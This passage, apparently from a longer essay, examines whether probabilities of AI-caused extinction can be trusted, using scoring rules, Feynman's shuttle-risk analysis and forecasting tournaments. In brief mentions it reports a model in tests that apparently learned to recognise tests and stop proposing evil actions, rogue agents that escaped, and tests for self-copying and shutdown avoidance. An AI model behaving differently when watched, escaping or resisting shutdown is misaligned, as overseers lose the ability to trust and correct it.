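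The best protection against a mistake in one argument is another argument that doesn't share it. In 2008, Mangano and a colleague argued that black holes from the collider would quickly evaporate. They added that if black holes didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, and the Earth would already have stopped charged ones produced by cosmic rays without being destroyed. Finally, they argued that if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. Arguments about AI seldom support each other in this way. Carlsmith's six steps are parts of one argument, so a mistake in any of them changes the result.

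The formula can't show how likely an argument is to be wrong, or how high the risk is if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who allows for such mistakes has to guess, because no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his numbers.

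### Judgment and the news

In 2025 Carl Feynman, an AI engineer, told Liron Shapira, host of the interview show *Doom Debates*, that his p(doom) was 43%. When someone later remarked that forecasters who give precise numbers tend to be more accurate, Feynman explained in the comments that he had started with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels". Every few weeks something in the news made him more or less worried, and he adjusted the number by a few points. It had once been in the 70s and was now 41%. He considered the adjustments easier to defend than the starting point.

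Feynman last raised his estimate after tests of Anthropic's Claude. Over several versions the model had proposed evil actions more and more often, and then it suddenly stopped. Feynman thought it had become clever enough to recognise a test, which he had predicted in about 2002. He last lowered his estimate after a number of prominent people signed a statement against building superintelligence, so it evidently takes into account how people might respond as well as how the machines behave.

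The size of Feynman's adjustment would show how strong he thinks the evidence is. He didn't say how far he moved after the Claude tests, but suppose he went from 41% to 44%. His odds would rise by 13%, from 41:59 to 44:56, which means he would consider the result 1.13 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. This seems a reasonable weight for ambiguous evidence, since a model might also stop proposing evil because its training had worked.

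Feynman's starting point has influenced his number much more than the news has. In moving from 50% to 41%, he has cut the odds of doom by a net 30% or so. Someone who started at 1% and read everything in the same way would now be at 0.7%. To reach Feynman's 41%, she would need evidence about 100 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, and years of news have given him no evidence that strong in either direction. The two could agree about every event since they started and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

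A listener can check a starting probability chosen by feel only against the speaker's other beliefs. Suppose a man puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He also says he would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI system shut down a country's power grid, and he thinks there is a 1% chance of such a shutdown. Then his risk must already be at least 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times what he said. He can change any of the three numbers to make them fit, but whichever he changes, he has to say what he expects AI to do in the next few years and how much it would worry him.

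## Whether forecasts of rare events can be checked for calibration

People might trust a p(doom) even if they can't follow how somebody arrived at it, just as they trust a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right. That kind of trust depends on a complete record of the person's past forecasts and a fair way to score them.

### Marking a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against the outcome. The best known is the Brier score,

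(f − x)^2,

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and it rains, she scores (0.9 − 1)^2, or 0.01. If it stays dry, she scores 0.9^2, or 0.81. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score for a forecast probability f is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.11 on a wet day and 2.30 on a dry one.

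Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9^2 + 0.9 × 0.1^2, or 0.09. If she says 0% or 20% instead, it rises to 0.10, which is worse. Without the squaring, her expected score would be 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%, so she would do better to misstate her belief.

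Good calibration is only part of a good score. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she isn't telling anyone which days are more likely to be wet. To score well, she also has to give higher probabilities on the days when it rains than on the days when it doesn't.

The two rules differ most for small probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
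|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If the event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who said 1% from one who said one in a million. The logarithmic score penalizes the second forecaster three times as much as the first, and the penalty is infinite for anyone who said zero.

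### What one outcome can show

Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction by September 2036 at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The sceptic gets the better score under either rule, but that is weak evidence that he was right, because survival had a 90% chance on Hubinger's figure and a 99.9% chance on the sceptic's. A listener who had thought the two figures equally likely to be correct should now give Hubinger's a 47% chance of being correct and the sceptic's 53%.

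Extinction would be much stronger evidence, since it is 100 times as likely on Hubinger's figure, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If anyone is alive to score them, extinction hasn't happened, so the lower forecast gets the better score and a forecast of zero gets a perfect one. Forecasts of extinction therefore can't show who is good at making them. Any useful record has to come from other unlikely events that people can survive.

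### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even such a record would not help, because overestimating rare events, even badly, barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% for an event with a true chance of one in a million. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G. They conclude that nobody could ever detect such a habit from a track record.

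Their answer depends on F and G forecasting different events. In a footnote, they compare the tiny expected gap between the two averages with the variance of each forecaster's whole score, which they put at about 0.1. Nearly all of that variance comes from events with ordinary probabilities. F might get more coin-flip questions than G, or have worse luck with them, for reasons unrelated to the floor.

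A baker who suspects that one of his two scales reads a gram heavy has the same choice. He can weigh the same loaf on both scales and see the difference at once. He could also weigh different loaves on each scale and compare the averages, but he would need many loaves because their weights vary by much more than a gram.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not calculate how F and G compare when they forecast the same events, but the calculation is short. G's floor, ε, is 0.01, and p is the true probability of an event. When p is above ε, F and G give the same number and get the same score whatever happens, so those events do not affect the comparison. For the remaining events, the calculation under the Brier rule is as follows.

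- On an event with p below ε, G's expected score is worse than F's by (ε − p)^2. Averaged over all events, including those where the gap is zero, this is ε^3/3, or about 0.00000033 per event.
- The actual gap on such an event depends on whether it happens, and the two possible values differ by 2(ε − p). The variance of the gap is therefore 4p(1 − p)(ε − p)^2, which averages about ε^4/3 over all events.
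- After N events the total gap has a mean of N × ε^3/3 and a standard deviation of about the square root of N × ε^4/3. By the normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero.
- Solving for N gives 1.645^2 × 3/ε^2, or about 81,000.

Under the logarithmic rule, the mean and variance of the gap are both about ε^2/4 per event, so N is 1.645^2 × 4/ε^2, or about 108,000.

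| | Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same events | Of these, events below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100,000,000 | 108,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | about 1,000,000,000,000 | 81,000 | 800 |

Only the events in the last column do any work, so a researcher who set out to test G could skip the rest and ask both forecasters about 1,000 very unlikely events. The normal approximation is rough here, because only four or five of those 1,000 would happen, but it wouldn't be wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out constant factors. With them, their own logarithmic figure would be nearer two billion, so the difference between the two set-ups is even larger than the table suggests.)

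A thousand rare events is still a lot to ask about, but forecasting tournaments normally put the same questions to everyone, and G's error is small. The events to which he assigns 1% have true probabilities averaging 0.5%, so his forecasts for them are about double what they should be. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who overestimate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of thousands, and that larger error is easier to detect.

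### Counting what didn't happen

A checker can test whether someone's probabilities are too high without a second forecaster or a scoring rule. Suppose a man gives a 1% chance to each of 299 independent events and none of them happens. If he was right about all of them, the probability of that outcome was 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the checker can reject his 1% as too high at the usual 5% significance level. If he had said 10%, 29 events would be enough, since the probability that none would happen is 0.9^29, or 4.7%.

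| Stated probability | Events needed, if none happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The number of forecasts needed to show that a stated probability is too high, if none of the events happens, is about three divided by that probability. If a forecaster gives each of 150 quiet countries a 1% chance of a coup next year, and does the same the year after, she has made 300 forecasts, and two years without a coup would count against her. So people can detect exaggerated probabilities for rare events, at least where there are many cases to check.

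The events must be independent, or close to it. Someone who gives each of 299 cities a 1% chance of a nuclear attack this year is making closer to one forecast than 299, because if no nuclear war breaks out, all of the cities will be spared together. The test also misses small exaggerations. If the true probability is 0.5%, at least one of the 299 events will happen 78% of the time, and a forecaster who said 1% will pass. This is why catching G takes about 1,000 rare events rather than 299.

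Underestimates are much quicker to detect. If someone gives each of the 299 events a one-in-a-million chance and even one happens, her forecasts implied a probability of only about 0.03% for that result. Narayanan and Kapoor think this asymmetry leads forecasters to give higher probabilities. The logarithmic score penalizes a missed disaster severely and a false alarm hardly at all, so in their view it is rational for a forecaster with only a rough range in mind to report its higher end.

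Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% gets her best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this in another footnote, and suggest that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. The mean is higher because 1% is so much larger than the other two possibilities. But if she is right about the three possibilities, such events would happen about 0.37% of the time, so she isn't exaggerating by reporting the mean.

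Testing Hubinger's 10% by counting outcomes would require watching 29 separate civilisations go through the same decade. This is impossible, so the check has to use smaller or older risks that resemble this one in some way.

### The Space Shuttle

People disagreed about the small risk of losing a NASA Space Shuttle while its flight record was still short, and that record later grew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

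The 24 space shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster all returned safely, but that didn't settle whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% at the higher risk and nearly 100% at the lower. Taking those flights as proof of the lower risk was a mistake, and taking a few years of survival as proof that AI is harmless is the same mistake.

The two estimates in 1986 differed in where they came from. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Feynman set aside the early flights, in which designers were still finding their mistakes, and guessed 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, which doubled the risk.

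He treated the main engines similarly. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. He allowed for one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Other estimates were 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer, and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management.

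The managers' reasoning was much weaker. In one document, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA's space shuttles flew 135 missions before the program ended in 2011, and two shuttles were lost, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing two or more was 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. Feynman collected these estimates after the first loss, so a stricter test uses only the 110 flights after *Challenger*, one of which was lost. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% on the engineers' figure and about 1 in 900 on the managers'.

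The shuttle's two losses in 135 flights show that the managers' estimate was too low, but they are too few to determine whether the engineers should have said 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. Any rate between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 20 is plausible. The case is also famous because the managers were wrong, while the many projects whose managers gave low figures and never had an accident get little attention.

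Feynman also criticized how officials interpreted near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. People can have the same argument about whether July's rogue OpenAI agents are reassuring because they killed nobody or worrying because they were never meant to get out.

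### Forecasts over decades

Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from short-range questions. In the Good Judgment Project, the study that made superforecasters famous, most forecasts ran for one to six months. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for old long-range forecasts to check whether anyone could do as well over ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why he learned little from them.

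Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but still hard to check. One from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Hardly any study compared its forecasts with a simple baseline, such as continuing the existing trend, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been easy. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the organisers of the best-known exercises never checked how accurate their forecasts had been, which also suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

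One long-range experiment avoided most of these faults. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters judged how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, how likely particular borders were to change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

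Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists, so they were not simply raising false alarms. On borders the two groups scored about the same, 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for generalists. Accuracy fell the further ahead people forecast, and it fell two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

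This is decent evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but very little evidence about small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of the cases changed over 25 years, so that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting the changes. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero, so they would have given the same answer for a risk of 4% as for one in a million. Zero made up 65% of all answers. The samples were also small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

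The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the study's closest equivalent to a p(doom). Specialists in proliferation said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists' average score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where higher is worse, so the specialists would have looked like the worse forecasters. We can't tell from 25 years without nuclear use whether the specialists judged the danger better or the world was lucky.

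For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score because it makes forecasters as afraid of missing a disaster as everyone else is. This would change forecasters' incentives, but it wouldn't increase the number of disasters they can learn from.

They also found that people don't add up risk over time well. A constant risk of 10% every five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower figures for later dates than this arithmetic requires, apparently because they stayed too close to their first number. A person's p(doom) estimates for 2030 and 2100 may therefore be inconsistent, even if she thought hard about each.

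### Whether the skill carries over

A forecaster's p(doom) may not be trustworthy even if she has passed every available test, including a thousand questions about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would prepare for aliens, because skill at predicting elections has so little to do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is about as different from anything forecasters have a record on as an alien landing is from an election.

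The comparison is a little unfair, since people who forecast extinction from AI usually give reasons, and some forecasting skills, such as noticing when a story has too many steps, might help with any subject. But in Tetlock's experiment, expertise helped with only one of two neighbouring subjects, nuclear proliferation and border disputes. If skill doesn't reliably transfer between subjects that close, we can't assume that skill at forecasting elections transfers to superintelligence.

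Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thought the tournament's extinction figures might be too high or too low, but he still wanted them recorded so that people could say where they disagreed.

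A forecaster's record on nearer-term questions about AI would be more relevant than a record on elections. If one group had predicted rogue agents, failed safety tests and the pace of new models much better than another, we would have some reason to prefer its view of what comes next. That reason is strong only if the nearer events are related to the risk of extinction. Karger described a later project in which sceptical and worried forecasters looked for questions that would settle their dispute by 2030. They expected the best question to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two groups.

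AI systems could make part of this work much faster. Few people would want to answer 3,000 questions about events with a 0.1% chance, but a language model can do it in an afternoon, and other models can write the questions and check the answers. The questions can cover a period that has already passed, as long as it came after the end of the model's training data, so researchers don't have to wait for the results. Researchers have already trained language models to forecast with better calibration, including on kinds of questions that were not in their training. But good calibration on average doesn't show that events a model gives a 0.1% chance happen 0.1% of the time, because a test of a few hundred ordinary questions can miss almost any error at that level. A model that passed the larger test would still have the same problem as a person who passed it, since none of the 3,000 questions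 would be about human extinction.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasters against each other instead of against the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong records on ordinary questions and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Both groups get a question nobody can check, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more for a closer prediction. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the answers are in.

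The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the answer carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the true answer as the one people would naturally converge on if they can't talk to each other but expect one another to aim for accuracy.

People rewarded for giving the same answer may not settle on the most careful one. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if all three give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could each say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once all three have settled on any of these, none of them gains by changing their own answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too, provided that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who does the work reaches the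 same answer.

A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased. In the paper's model, she cares about both the truth and the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the other group to say. If she expects no bias, these are the same number and she gives her honest estimate. If she thinks the risk of extinction is 1%, expects the other group's median to be 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias in others with equally strong records. This is reasonable for elections, but their records don't show whether they are biased about extinction from AI.

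Private knowledge is a related problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues would use large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Karger and colleagues would also keep the membership anonymous to prevent friends in opposite groups from agreeing on their answers in advance.

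The method was first tested on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. One group competed for accuracy prizes under the Brier rule, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had only a lottery. On the main measure, the panel-matching group was as accurate as the Brier group, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group. Participants could look up the history of all ten quantities, so the experiment shows that the method works where evidence is plentiful.

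In the more ambitious test, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies. Nobody could check most of these estimates, because the policies were hypothetical. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and their rankings of the policies by lives saved agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). Both the ranking and the size of the effects looked sensible. The forecasters estimated that compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together would save the most lives, more than 40,000. Later research on real policies supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

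One part of the exercise could be checked against what happened. With no sudden change of policy, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 Americans had died of the disease by the end of September. The actual 2020 number was close to the level the forecasters had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Still, their medians for both years were much too low, even though they were skilled, were paid to think hard, and could read about the disease every day. The scoring could not have revealed this error, because it measured only how far their forecasts were from each other.

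The main objection to using reciprocal scoring for extinction is that it does not penalise an error shared by both groups. If both believe the risk is 5% when it is really 0.01%, or 60%, everyone collects the full prize. Without a record of past outcomes, there is no reason to think that errors will cancel out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present reciprocal scoring as a supplement to objective scores, and they would also use it to judge which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking. It may suit those tasks better, because a sceptic who can predict what worried experts will say has at least understood their argument, whoever turns out to be right.

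After the Covid-19 exercise, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes altered them, by about 15% on average. That is reassuring for a first attempt, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect later ones to go worse. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its extinction questions, and its organisers published the medians. Forecasters in a second round can look up those medians and will know that the other group can too, so a forecaster who copied the old median might earn most of the prize without thinking about AI.

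## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more careful estimates than people give in interviews. From June to October, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Some were experts on these risks, and the others were superforecasters, chosen for their record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants worked from written definitions and dates, gave their reasons, and revised their forecasts in teams. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for good reasons, and it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030.

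Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of each group. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in her text, but her tables list 88 superforecasters. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives 89 superforecasters, so Hadshar's text probably swaps the two numbers.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

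The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity), the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Only about 30 people answered as AI experts. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The two groups disagreed proportionally more about near dates than distant ones. The AI experts' probability of extinction was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The superforecasters put the probability for 2030 at one in a million. The dispute is therefore partly about timing. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2050, while the AI experts placed a little under two-thirds of it there.

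The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. That probability is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so most of the gap between their medians for extinction (3% and 0.38%) comes from disagreement over whether a catastrophe will happen.

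The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

The teams' written arguments help explain the low numbers for extinction. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. Others replied that it would only have to succeed once, that it could use engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and that it might improve itself until it found a method nobody had thought of.

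After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour or to change the world as much, would arrive by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, so AGI may account for slightly less than the full rise. Even with AGI assumed, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before, so the two groups disagree mainly about what AGI would do.

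Both groups nevertheless thought AI deserved more attention. When the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the dangers, each group gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

### Four months without agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. The format may be part of the reason. In the comments, participants recalled that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that replies could take more than a week. One participant had forgotten his own reasoning by the time he got a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

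Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would show the same pattern. The second is harder to explain without bias, because these participants had spent months reading what the others thought.

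The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth by reciprocal score had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, the lower figures deserve more weight. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting each other. They belong to a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate is more likely to guess correctly that the superforecasters' median is low.

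The way the experts were recruited may have raised their estimates. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of neural networks is little help in estimating the chance of a nuclear war, so a person's p(doom) probably depends on her general outlook as well as on what she knows about AI.

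### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the questions about AI, both groups had expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
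| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the results are closely related and the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

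The experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by a factor of 60 and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

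Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those. The no-change rule would also give extinction a probability of zero, so its success on these 38 questions is no reason to trust it about AI.

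The institute then found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any long-range risk, including extinction, so a reader can't use the 38 results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. This also weakens the case for trusting the lower estimates from people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts, because the participants who were most accurate about real events didn't tend to give lower estimates.

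Correcting for the superforecasters' larger mistake about AI progress might raise their figure for extinction, but their answers to the follow-up question suggest that it would stay below the experts' figure. When they assumed AGI by 2070, they gave 1%, half of what the AI experts in the same survey gave without that assumption. A superforecaster can admit to having been wrong about the pace of AI and still think that the experts exaggerate the danger.

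The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a much smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read, talked on video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the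 discussions.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The project was more useful for finding where the two groups disagreed. Both gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

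The two groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. These forecasts cover much more than extinction, and none of the forecasters will live to see whether they were right. The forecasts do show that many of the sceptics think AI could go badly wrong, and many of them regarded even their own low estimates for this century as worryingly high.

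Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

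An invented example shows why answering a good question can do so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried woman puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is an 80% chance that testers will find these abilities. She will go up to 22% if they do and down to 12% if they don't. A sceptical man puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks there is a 30% chance that testers will find them. He will go up to 0.3% if they do and down to about 0.01% if they don't. Weighted by the chance each person gives to each result, their new estimates average out to about their current ones. If the testers find the abilities, both people become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 19.9 points to 21.7. If the testers find nothing, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. The woman gives that only a 20% chance, so she should expect the gap to stay almost the same on average.

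A commenter on the institute's account thought the failure to agree counted mainly against the worried group. If a long argument cannot persuade clever people with good forecasting records, he wrote, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future turn out wrong. He also suspected that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because they believe their work is extremely important. His argument has some force, but forecasting skill may not carry over to this subject, and the sceptics did not persuade the worried group either. Both groups thought that seeing their peers change their minds would be among the best reasons to change their own, which suggests that the disagreement is partly social.

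### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a way to find better questions by interviewing experts. The interviewer asks an expert for her probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and then for an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. He can then ask her to suppose that the event has happened and name a later event that would change her new probability. Each event she names becomes a branch of the tree and a question with written resolution criteria.

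For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely the event in each question was and how their estimate of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate considerably. They expressed this as a percentage of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction.

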